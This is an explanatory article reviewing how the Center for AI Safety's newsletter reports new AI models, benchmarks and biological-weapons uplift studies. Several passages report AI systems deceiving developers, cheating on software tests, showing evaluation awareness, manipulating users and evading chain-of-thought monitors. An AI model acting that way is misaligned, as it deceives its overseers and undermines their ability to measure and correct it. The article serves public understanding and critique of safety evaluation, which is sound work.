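# How the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter reports new AI models and dangerous capabilities

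## What is the AI Safety Newsletter, and how does it measure new models?

The AI Safety Newsletter is a free publication of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco. CAIS researches the risks of AI, runs courses and a computing cluster for others who study them, and campaigns for safety standards. According to *AISN #45* (2024), its mission is to reduce "societal-scale risks from AI". The first issue, *AI Safety Newsletter #1*, went out on 10 April 2023, about four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It covered opinion polls, ChatGPT plugins and jobs, and opened with a promise that CAIS still prints at the top of issues: "No technical background required." Much of the coverage since then has been about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the best performance of their time.

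Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), shares the byline on issue 2 in the Effective Altruism Forum's list of the *AI Safety Newsletter*, and on issue 86, published on 24 November 2026. His co-writers vary, and in August 2024 they were Corin Katzke, Julius Simonelli and Alexa Pan. The archive page of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) lists Laura Hiscott first on every issue since June 2026, with Alice Blair also named on two of them. The newsletter began as a weekly, settled at about one issue every two weeks by 2024, slowed to about one every three weeks in the first half of 2026, and has come out every two weeks again since July.

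The newsletter's readership has grown quickly. CAIS reported "more than 20,000" subscribers in autumn 2024 and more than 24,000 that December, three times as many as a year earlier. The latest dated figure is "over 44,000", from a copy of the newsletter's site that Longterm Wiki saved on 20 March 2026 for its *AI Safety Newsletter #40* page.

### How an issue works

Most issues have two or three stories, followed by one-line links under headings such as "Government" and "Industry". Each story is a series of claims in bold, usually one sentence each, with the evidence underneath. The story on OpenAI's o1 in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #42*, from autumn 2024, is typical. One bold sentence says that OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before it answers. Another says that o1 beats earlier models, and is followed by results in coding, mathematics and science. A later one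 covers weapons risk, and is followed by the ratings from OpenAI's own tests.

The bold text makes a story easy to skim, but qualifications and attributions tend to be in the plain text, where a skimming reader won't see them. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* (April 2025), a sentence in bold states flatly that public AI systems shouldn't have highly dual-use virology capabilities. Only the next sentence attributes this claim to the paper under discussion. Some claims in bold are also based on argument rather than measurement. For example, Issue 74 (2026) claims that developers cannot reliably defend against "AI betrayal" (adversaries turning an AI against its own users), and supports this mostly by reasoning about how much data developers would have to check.

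The AI Safety Newsletter may give a new model a full story or almost no coverage. OpenAI's o3 was a major release, but issue 52 gives it one line under "Other news". The model also appears in that issue's lead story, as the top scorer on a new virology test. It is reasonable for a safety newsletter to give more space to a finding about a dangerous skill than to a release, but this makes the amount of coverage a model gets a poor guide to how big an advance it was.

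The stories use a few technical terms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. A system card is the report in which a developer describes a model's capabilities and safety tests at release; the o1 story refers readers to one for details. A dual-use capability is an ability that can be used for both beneficial work and serious harm. Virology is the standard example, because the troubleshooting skills that help a vaccine laboratory would also help someone growing a pathogen. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and CAIS warned about jailbreaks in issue 1.

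Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with an AI model than without it. Measuring it requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. A benchmark score alone isn't enough, because a model might answer hard virology questions very well and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory.

### Two benchmarks: an exam and a pile of freelance work

CAIS and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) because older tests had become too easy for AI models. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced it, leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge. HLE has 2,500 questions, some with images, across dozens of subjects. All are multiple-choice or short-answer, so software can mark them.

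Subject experts wrote the questions, and a question was accepted only if the AI models of the time failed it. It then had to pass two rounds of expert review, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #46* (2025). Scale Labs, the Scale AI group that publishes results, used reviewers with graduate degrees and later dropped questions whose answers a web search could find. Early models scored badly partly because the organisers had picked questions that such models got wrong.

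HLE measures each model's accuracy, which is the share of questions it gets right, and its calibration error, which compares its stated confidence with how often it is right. Testers group the answers by stated confidence and find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share correct. They then square the gaps, average them weighted by group size, and take the square root. If a model gives 90% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 40 right, its calibration error is 50 percentage points. If it gave 40% confidence each time instead, the error would be zero.

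Both numbers depend on the answer key, which has problems. When the key is wrong, a correct and confident answer loses a mark and also counts as overconfident. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, according to Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The HLE team reproduced part of the finding. A newer copy of the article adds that the team has since launched HLE-Rolling, a version that it keeps correcting.

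CAIS told readers in issue 46 that a high score would show expert-level knowledge but not the skills of an agent, an AI system that carries out a long task by itself. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), also from CAIS and Scale AI, tests those skills. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. In one, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different centre stone. The agent gets the client's brief and files and does the whole job. Human judges then compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects where they rate the AI's work as at least as good, with no partial credit.

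*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported the first results, in which the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. In 2026, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reported a best rate of 15.8%, or 38 projects. Some of that rise may come from changes in how the models are tested. CAIS now runs each model in the strongest agent software for its family, allows up to 24 hours per project, and adds a critic agent that sends poor work back for revision. It also gave the top scorer a budget of $150 per project instead of the usual $50, because that model costs more to run.

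Human judging makes the RLI slow and expensive, so CAIS tried an automated judge. It ranked the models in roughly the right order but greatly inflated the newest models' scores, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% when human judges had given it 6.25%. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The model delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator. The actual 3D file was crude and untextured, which a judge can only discover by opening it.

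### The Risk Index

CAIS uses its AI Dashboard to assess whether a model is dangerous, which neither benchmark was designed to do. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* presented the dashboard on 2 December 2025. It ranks frontier models on three leaderboards, for text, vision and risk. CAIS itself runs the same tests on every model, which is an advantage over comparing figures from different companies' system cards.

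The risk leaderboard uses the Risk Index, which is the average score on six tests of hazardous behaviour. It runs from 0 to 100, and lower is safer. The table lists the six tests as of launch, with scores for two invented models.

| Test | What a high score means | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | The model gives useful answers to dual-use biology questions | 10 | 95 |
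| Agent Red Teaming | Jailbreaks work on it | 45 | 30 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | Its stated confidence is far from its accuracy | 70 | 35 |
| MASK | Under pressure it deliberately gives false answers | 45 | 20 |
| Machiavelli | It schemes and deceives in text-based scenarios | 40 | 25 |
| TextQuests Harm | It takes harmful actions in text adventure games | 30 | 15 |
| **Risk Index** | | **40.0** | **36.7** |

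Model B is rated safer, even though it helps with almost any dual-use virology question and Model A almost never does. Each test counts for one sixth of the average, so B's 85 extra points on virology add only about 14. B more than makes up for them by being less overconfident, harder to jailbreak and better behaved in games. A reader who saw only the two averages wouldn't know that B is far more likely to help with virology questions. The text of issue 66 gave an average of 33.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, which CAIS called the safest frontier model at the time, but no score on any single test.

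The equal weights are also odd because text-based games and scenarios make up a third of the index, and none of the six tests is specifically about helping with cyberattacks.

There's a decent case for measuring overconfidence on exam questions, because a model that sounds certain and is often wrong will mislead people who rely on it, including some doctors and engineers. But the harms from overconfidence and from help with virology differ enormously in size, and a plain average of the scores ignores that difference. This weakness is common among safety benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 of them, found that 79% reduce safety to pass or fail and ignore severity.

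CAIS's own research gives another reason to keep the two apart. In a 2024 paper on "safetywashing", summarised in *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, CAIS researchers warned that developers can pass off general improvements in capability as progress on safety. They found that calibration error was barely correlated with capability, while weaponization risk got worse as models became more capable.

On HLE, more capable models do seem to have lower calibration error. In Scale AI's results of 1 May 2026, which the newer *Humanity's Last Exam* article reproduces, Mistral Medium 3 got 4.5% of answers right with a calibration error of 77, while GPT-5.4 Pro got 44% right with an error of 38. For both models, accuracy plus error comes to about 82, which is a rough upper limit on average stated confidence. GPT-5.4 Pro's error may therefore be lower only because it was right more often, not because it stated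 less confidence. The Risk Index would still count that lower error as lower risk. Greater knowledge of virology raises the index unless the model refuses to share it, and the two effects can cancel out in an average. Overconfidence should be scored separately.

### The publisher's interests

CAIS has a stake in what the newsletter reports. It builds tests and reports their results, campaigns for regulation, and asks readers for donations in the newsletter, including in issues 40, 42 and 66. Because CAIS exists to reduce the risks of AI, it also has a reason to find those risks newsworthy.

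The newsletter usually discloses CAIS's role in the benchmarks it reports. The virology story in issue 52 opens by naming CAIS as one of the two main groups behind the test. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* ranks a Meta model first on a benchmark of political manipulation and, in the same sentence, credits CAIS with developing the benchmark. But the o1 story in issue 42 invites readers to submit questions for a harder benchmark, with $500,000 in awards, and only the footer makes clear that the benchmark is CAIS's own. Issue 66 labels the RLI as CAIS's work but lists HLE and the virology test without mentioning that CAIS helped to make them. It also calls the dashboard's results "independent evaluations", though they are independent only of the companies that sell the models, not of the people who wrote the tests.

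The political interest is easier to miss. In 2024 the CAIS Action Fund, the group's advocacy arm, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing for the largest AI models. Issue 40 led with the bill but disclosed the co-sponsorship in half a clause in the third paragraph, between the name of the senator who introduced the bill and a description of its aims. The story never explained what the Action Fund is. CAIS also wrote in the story that the senator "rightly observes" that many critics misunderstand the bill. One reader who overlooked the disclosure commented that they had thought people at CAIS were involved and that the newsletter should perhaps make this clear, but conceded that they had been skimming and might have missed it. Issue 42, which reported the governor's veto, disclosed the co-sponsorship in a separate sentence, in brackets at the end of the opening paragraph.

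## How has it reported new models, from GPT-4 to GPT-6?

GPT-4 came out before the newsletter began, so the first model story, in issue 1, was about OpenAI's new plugins for ChatGPT, which let it browse the web, run code and operate other companies' software, such as Gmail. Around a week after OpenAI announced them, Anthropic connected its model to Zapier, a service that can take actions in more than 5,000 apps. The Center for AI Safety warned that such connections removed a safeguard. Until then, language models had only produced text, and a person had to act on it for it to have any effect in the world.

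Issue 1 gives no test results for GPT-4. Its only figure on the effect of plugins is an economic estimate that such tools would raise the share of jobs exposed to language models from 14% to 46%. CAIS also claimed in bold that competition had overruled safety concerns, though the text underneath was more careful, saying that OpenAI had likely put pressure on Anthropic. The evidence was mostly that Anthropic connected its model to similar tools about a week after OpenAI's announcement. CAIS may be right, but a week is very little time to plan and build such a connection, so Anthropic may have started before the announcement.

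Issue 21, in September 2023, covered Google DeepMind's Gemini before its launch. When CAIS reported on o1, it compared the model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

### o1 and thinking time

OpenAI launched o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024. The company had used reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to make the model work through a long chain of steps before answering. The Center for AI Safety's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (issue 42) reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions like those on Codeforces, while GPT-4o ranked in the 11th. o1 also placed among the top 500 students in the US on a qualifying exam for the national mathematics olympiad, and it beat experts with PhDs on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

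A percentile ranks a model against other contestants, so the jump from GPT-4o's 11th percentile to o1's 89th doesn't mean o1 solved eight times as many problems. Where many contestants have similar skill, a moderate improvement can move a model past most of them. CAIS gave no scores for GPQA Diamond or for two other benchmarks on which it reported gains. It also gave capability results for "o1" but risk ratings for "o1-preview" and "o1-mini", without explaining how the three differ.

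More important, OpenAI reported that o1 kept improving with more computing power, whether it was used for reinforcement learning or for thinking longer about each question. CAIS added that both trends held "on log scales" but didn't explain the phrase, and readers without a technical background would need an explanation. It means that each equal improvement requires multiplying the computing power by the same amount. If ten times as much thinking adds ten points to a score, adding twenty points takes a hundred times as much.

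CAIS wrote that if the trend held, developers could get round the limits of pretraining, the first stage of training on huge amounts of text, by using more computing power when the model answers. It also wrote that o1's results might mark a step change in reasoning. Later releases support that judgement. DeepSeek built a competitive reasoning model within months, and OpenAI later made a reasoning model one half of GPT-5. CAIS also reported that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had found that o1-preview could act deceptively towards its developers in some tests.

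### DeepSeek-R1 and the six million dollars

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. R1 performed about as well as o1 in mathematics, coding and science. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) handled the best-known number about DeepSeek well in issue 47. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $6 million on computing power. CAIS explained that this covered training V3, the earlier model on which R1 was built, and left out other development costs. It added that DeepSeek may have trained its model partly on the output of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation, in which case OpenAI had paid for some of the work. These caveats are in the same sentence as the $6 million, so even a hurried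 reader will probably see them.

The scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) needed a similar warning. When R1 came out, its 9.4% was the highest score of any publicly available system. On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, which got 13% at its highest effort setting, and three days later Deep Research, which got 26.5%. Read as a series, these scores almost triple within weeks.

But Deep Research was a version of OpenAI's o3 model that could browse the web and run Python code. CAIS mentioned these tools but didn't explain that they affect the comparison, because browsing turns a closed-book exam into an open-book one. Scale Labs later removed searchable questions, which confirms that this was a real problem for the test. Some of the gap between 13% and 26.5% must also reflect the difference between o3-mini and the full o3. We can't separate the two effects using the scores, so the rise from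 9.4% to 13% is the safer measure of progress.

### GPT-5: a consolidation

In August 2025, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gave GPT-5 the only full story in issue 61, *OpenAI Releases GPT-5*. CAIS judged that GPT-5 led on most tests but was no great leap over competitors' models or OpenAI's own recent ones, and called it a "consolidation" of features that OpenAI had added since GPT-4.

The story supports this well. GPT-5 was two models, a quick one that improved on GPT-4o and a reasoning model comparable to o3, with a system that chose between them for each request. It came second to xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract pattern recognition, and didn't improve on o3 on several coding benchmarks. CAIS pointed out that the quick model was cheap enough to serve ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. Making it that cheap meant that GPT-5 lacked some of the improvements in handling long texts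 that OpenAI had made in GPT-4.1.

GPT-5 was a large advance over GPT-4 as it was in 2023. GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) at once, while GPT-5 could take in 256,000, the length of two to three novels. GPT-5 could also search the web, run code, generate images and reason at length. CAIS argued that this was the better comparison, which seems right, because a company that releases improvements every few months will rarely make a dramatic advance in a single launch, even if it achieves a lot over two years.

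Some of the evidence was thin. CAIS reported that GPT-5 had the best score on HLE, CAIS's own benchmark, but didn't give the score. The most useful figures in the story were probably those for hallucination, which is when a model makes things up. In difficult conversations about health, OpenAI had found a rate of 1.6% for GPT-5's reasoning model, against 12.9% for o3, an eightfold reduction.

*GPT-5 is no slowdown*, written for another AI newsletter, Transformer, the day after the launch, agreed that the model was incremental. But it argued that several commentators had misunderstood what OpenAI had built when they jumped to the conclusion that AI progress was slowing down. Rohan Pandey, who had worked on GPT-5, said that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had used roughly 100 times more computing power in pretraining, and that GPT-5 had not. Without that increase, GPT-5 is poor evidence that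 scaling has stopped working.

Transformer also included a measurement of the trend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that GPT-5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a person two hours and 17 minutes, a record at the time. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, called the model "somewhat above-trend". CAIS gave no such figure. Its point about frequent releases explains why GPT-5 felt disappointing, but would hold whether progress was speeding up or slowing down. Most readers probably wanted to know which was happening, and Transformer's answer to that was better supported.

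The largest gap in the CAIS story is safety. It doesn't discuss deception or whether GPT-5 could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, although the o1 story had covered deception and dangerous capabilities a year earlier. Transformer, a general AI newsletter, reported more on GPT-5's safety. It said that OpenAI had given outside testers much more access than usual and had introduced "safe-completions", a way of training the model to be as helpful as possible within safety limits. It also quoted Barnes's warning that the world was not on track to safely handle models capable of multiple-day tasks.

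### Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5

By December 2025, CAIS had its own AI Dashboard and could report results it had measured itself. Issue 66, *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*, compared models on both capability and safety, which the newsletter's GPT-5 story had not done. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on both the text and vision leaderboards but ninth for safety on the Risk Index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released a week later, ranked second on both capability leaderboards and first for safety.

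CAIS gave a Risk Index score for Claude Opus 4.5 but only a rank for Gemini 3 Pro, and didn't say how many models it had ranked. Gemini's ninth place could mean a score close to Claude's or one far above it, so the ranks alone can't support CAIS's claim of "significant safety variation" between frontier models. On capability, CAIS reported that Gemini had gained more than ten points on some unnamed tests, and that Claude had beaten Gemini on SWE-Bench, a coding test, by 0.2 points, a lead too small to mean much.

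CAIS also summarised the two companies' own safety reports. Google acknowledged risky behaviour in some areas, and its internal tests showed that Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate users. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was safer than its earlier models but still vulnerable to some jailbreaks. It also found that the model tended towards dishonesty and "evaluation awareness", which means noticing that it is being tested. A model that notices a test may behave better during it than afterwards, so a good Risk Index score is weaker evidence of safety. CAIS reported both the score and the evaluation awareness but did not connect them.

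### Fable 5 and "more than quadrupled"

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The following month, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported in issue 76, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, that the model had completed 16.1% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The best score in October 2025 had been 2.5%. CAIS took the increase to suggest that the capabilities of leading models had "more than quadrupled" in eight months.

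"More than quadrupled" is accurate but understates the increase, which was more than sixfold. The scores rose from 2.5% to 16.1%, a factor of 6.4. With the best rate of 15.8% in CAIS's separate write-up, the factor is 6.3.

The word "capabilities" is a bigger problem, because the RLI gives no partial credit, so the number of passes can grow much faster than the quality of the work. Suppose 30 projects each need a quality of 70 out of 100. A model that improves from 69 to 71 on all of them goes from no passes to 30. CAIS's changes to its testing methods may also account for some of the rise from 2.5% to 16.1%. That rise is still very large, and clients care more about finished projects than about points of quality, but it doesn't show by what factor capability itself grew.

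CAIS described the trend as exponential. Between the two scores, the success rate doubled about every three months. At that pace it would reach 100% around March 2027, so the exponential trend could not continue beyond then. To support its description, CAIS cited EdgeBench, a benchmark from the Chinese company ByteDance that measures how quickly AI agents learn on the job. ByteDance chose tasks on which older and newer models initially do about equally well, then measured how fast each model improved. It found that learning speed was doubling every three months. The finding is useful independent evidence of rapid progress, though in a different skill.

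Fable 5 also scored about twice as high as the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.8. In its GPT-5 story, CAIS had told readers to expect continual improvements rather than "big jumps every two years". Fable 5 looks like a big jump on this benchmark, though the larger budget CAIS gave it may explain part of its lead.

### GPT-5.6 and the exam scores

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, after a limited preview. Its strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 45.5% on HLE, according to issue 77, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. Fable 5 scored 46.8%. The table lists the HLE results from these release stories.

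| Issue | Model | HLE score | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 (February 2025) | DeepSeek-R1 | 9.4% | None mentioned |
| 47 | o3-mini (high) | 13% | None mentioned |
| 47 | Deep Research | 26.5% | Web browsing and Python |
| 61 (August 2025) | GPT-5 | "State-of-the-art", no figure | Not stated |
| 66 (December 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | No figure | Not stated |
| 77 (July 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5% | Not stated |
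| 77 | Claude Fable 5 | 46.8% | Not stated |

The improvement was large, but its exact size is uncertain because CAIS didn't say whether the 2026 models used tools. If they didn't, the natural comparison is with o3-mini's 13%, and the best score grew 3.6 times in the 17 months to July 2026. If they could browse the web, the comparison is with Deep Research, and the score nearly doubled in that time.

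The gap of 1.3 percentage points between the two newest models is also too small to mean much. It amounts to about 32 of HLE's 2,500 questions, and errors in the answer key could easily reverse it. CAIS used the scores as evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing intensely", and they do show that the two companies were very close.

In the same story, CAIS reported that GPT-5.6 scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's Recursive Self-Improvement Index, which measures how well a model can help build its successors. This could be the most important number in the issue, since many researchers worry about AI that speeds up its own development. But CAIS didn't give either model's score or explain the scale, so readers can't tell whether 16.2 points is a lot.

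SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came out in the same week. CAIS judged both to be generally less capable than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic but comparable to versions of Claude and GPT from earlier in the year, which put them "just months behind". Grok 4.5 had come second on FrontierSWE, a coding benchmark. CAIS gave no HLE score for either model, so readers couldn't place them in the series.

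### A model that cheats on its tests

In issue 76, the Center for AI Safety reported that METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. This cheating affects how much any of the model's scores can show. Two weeks later, in issue 77, the Center shortened the finding to say that GPT-5.6 Sol cheats more than any other public model METR has assessed. The shorter version leaves out that the finding covered only software tasks in one test environment, and neither issue includes a cheating rate.

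CAIS rightly presented the cheating as a sign of misbehaviour, but neither issue mentions its most important consequence, which is that it gives readers a reason to doubt capability scores. The reporter Celia Ford's headline in Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* was that the model cheated so much that its testers couldn't measure it. If METR counts a task as passed when the model exploited a loophole, the result overstates what the model can do, but if METR counts it as failed, the result may understate it, because the model might have managed the task without cheating.

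CAIS reported that METR was somewhat reassured because OpenAI seemed to be catching the misbehaviour. METR also warned that future models might get better at hiding it.

### GPT-6 Astra and the November models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The next day, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) described the model as much more capable than earlier ones but also harder to monitor, and reported that some OpenAI employees were "deeply concerned". On 15 September, issue 81 of the newsletter, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), introduced the release together with the difficulty of monitoring the model for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what its developers intend. This was a clear change of emphasis from GPT-5, which CAIS had introduced mainly through benchmark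 results.

Developers often monitor a reasoning model by checking its chain of thought, the steps it writes out before answering. This works only if those steps show what the model is really doing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 28 pages on monitorability and about four on resistance to jailbreaks and similar attacks. OpenAI tested monitoring under ordinary and adversarial conditions, including how far the model can control its chain of thought and evade a monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a separate evaluation. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI had also announced that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

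The newsletter doesn't give every frontier model a main story. In its archive, only three of the twelve issues from June to November 2026 name a new model in the title or subtitle, and a fourth, issue 77, names only the companies releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month. Issue 85 came out on 10 November, probably too soon to cover either. In that issue, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covers the elections and a dispute over strategy among safety advocates.

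Issue 86, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), came out on 24 November, late enough to cover both models. But its main stories are Anthropic's stock market launch, new lawsuits against AI companies and the return of Nvidia's chief executive.

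## What has it reported about help with biological weapons and cyberattacks?

Biological weapons were the lead story in the Center for AI Safety (CAIS)'s *AI Safety Newsletter #10*, in June 2023. Researchers at MIT had given students in a course an hour to question chatbots such as ChatGPT about how to start a pandemic. The chatbots named four pathogens that could cause one and gave some advice on making them. CAIS concluded that progress in AI and biotechnology might give far more people the means to cause a worldwide disaster.

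Near the top of the story, CAIS wrote that current language models could give non-experts "detailed instructions" for creating pandemic pathogens. It acknowledged further down that, according to the researchers, no current model could provide complete instructions. The exercise also had no comparison group, such as similar students given an hour with a search engine, so it couldn't show that the chatbots had made anything easier.

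### A change of mind

Critics soon objected that the same information was in textbooks and online. The Center for AI Safety's *Reassessing AI and Biorisk* (issue 33, April 2024) called this "a fair criticism" and introduced the idea of marginal risk, the risk an AI model adds to what is already possible without it. CAIS deserves credit for this, though it didn't mention that issue 10 of the newsletter had reported the study without raising the objection.

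OpenAI and the research institute RAND each tried to measure marginal risk by asking people to plan a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with only the internet. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024) tested two models with 36 participants, from novices to experts. Access to one model slightly lowered the plans' scores and access to the other slightly raised them, but neither difference was statistically significant.

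OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024) tested GPT-4 with 50 experts with PhDs and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' scores by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, and the students' scores by 0.25 and 0.41. OpenAI didn't find these gains statistically significant either.

CAIS reported the two conclusions correctly but gave none of the numbers, so readers could think that the chatbots had made no difference. A non-significant result means only that chance could explain the difference, and in a trial of 36 people chance can explain quite a large one. CAIS described the risk as language models helping novices, but in OpenAI's trial the experts' accuracy improved more than three times as much as the students'. That gap could also be due to chance, but later trials suggest that how much chatbots help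 experts deserves more attention.

CAIS cautioned that some participants had used models trained to refuse questions about biological weapons, so people who got round the refusals might gain more. This applies mainly to RAND's study, where participants ran into refusals, because OpenAI gave its participants a research version of GPT-4 with weaker guardrails. CAIS also noted that critics thought OpenAI had set its bar for statistical significance too high. A high bar protects against false alarms. If a model has no effect and researchers make ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have about a 40% chance of at least one. But a high bar also makes real effects easier to miss, and with weapons that could kill millions, missing a real effect may be much worse than raising a false alarm.

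In a similar trial of Claude 3, participants using a version without safeguards were slightly more accurate and efficient, but the gain fell short of Anthropic's threshold for an internal review. CAIS's conclusion, which fits all three trials, was that chatbots were "not clearly a biosecurity threat" but that future ones could be.

The same story distinguished chatbots from biological design tools, which are models trained on genetic or protein data. Chatbots might let more people make known weapons, while design tools might make weapons deadlier. Epoch AI, a research group, had found that almost all of these design tools were open source, and that nearly all the leading ones were too small to fall under the US government's reporting rules. None of the three trials tested design tools, so the reassuring results don't cover them.

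### Two exams in dangerous knowledge

CAIS itself has mostly contributed benchmarks, which are cheaper and quicker to run than trials. With Scale AI, it built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of more than 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* (issue 32, March 2024) reports that the questions avoid hazardous information by asking about closely related topics. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

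CAIS also hoped that developers would use WMDP to check whether they had removed dangerous knowledge from a model. It reported on CUT, a method that retrains a model to behave like a novice on chosen topics. CUT lowered scores on WMDP and on a separate set of hazardous questions, and CAIS concluded that it lets developers "remove these dangerous capabilities". That conclusion is too strong, because CAIS had explained a few paragraphs earlier that further training can bring the knowledge back. CUT therefore offers little protection for an open-weight model, which anyone can retrain.

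The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), built mainly by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and the biosecurity group SecureBio, tests something closer to practical skill. The newsletter's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* (issue 52, April 2025) described its 322 questions about solving problems in laboratory work. Virologists with PhDs wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a web search. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% right, while human experts averaged 22.1%, and it beat 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialities. All but one of the frontier models tested did better than the experts.

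This was much stronger evidence than the MIT exercise because it included a human comparison and partly answered the textbook objection, since a terrorist can't look up knowledge that isn't online. The VCT team recommended that developers keep such skills out of public AI systems, check users' identities, and give access to researchers at institutions with proper safety procedures. CAIS reported that xAI had added safeguards as a result of the paper, but not what they were or how well they worked. It also didn't explain how identity checks could work for open-weight models.

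### From the exam to the laboratory

In a benchmark question, someone has already noticed that an experiment went wrong, worked out which details matter and described them. A novice has to do all that alone, and also needs the skill to put the answer into practice and the knowledge to recognize a bad one.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices written biology tests in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Novices who used language models were about four times as accurate as those who didn't, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models did alone, so even on written tests they weren't getting all the help the models could give.

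In a real laboratory the benefit was much less clear. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices tasks that resemble the steps of working with viruses. Those with language models did an estimated 1.4 times as well as those with only the internet, but the uncertainty range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have made novices do worse or more than doubled their success. The trial used models from mid-2025, and today's are far more capable.

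Experts may be the more urgent concern, because they already have the laboratory skills that novices lack. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes another written trial, in which PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI help and 0.37 with the internet alone. The difference was statistically significant, though even the best plans weren't fully workable. As of spring 2026, nobody seemed to have published a laboratory trial of AI uplift for experts.

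### Two ratings that grew in the retelling

OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini "medium" for the risk of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In issue 42, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) explained that models could "now meaningfully uplift experts in creating CBRN threats". This is close to OpenAI's general definition of "medium", but OpenAI's o1 system card (2024) reported more narrowly that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It added that they did not enable non-experts to create one, because doing so takes hands-on laboratory skill. CAIS left out the point about non-experts, which was probably what a worried reader most wanted to know.

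The Center for AI Safety's *Google Releases Veo 3* (2025) (issue 56) reported that Claude Opus 4 gave "a clear uplift" in trials of help with acquiring biological weapons. This is a fair summary, since Anthropic had reported a 2.53-fold improvement. But participants only wrote plans. Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported that even the best plan in its tests of novices contained mistakes that would make it fail in the real world. A ratio also doesn't show the starting point, since a rise from 10% to 25% gives about the same ratio as one from 30% to 76%.

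CAIS also wrote that Opus 4 was Anthropic's first model to "meet" ASL-3, which it described as a label for models that pose substantial risk. This overstated what Anthropic had found. ASL-3 is a set of security and deployment protections, and Anthropic called its decision to apply them "precautionary and provisional" because it hadn't established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require them.

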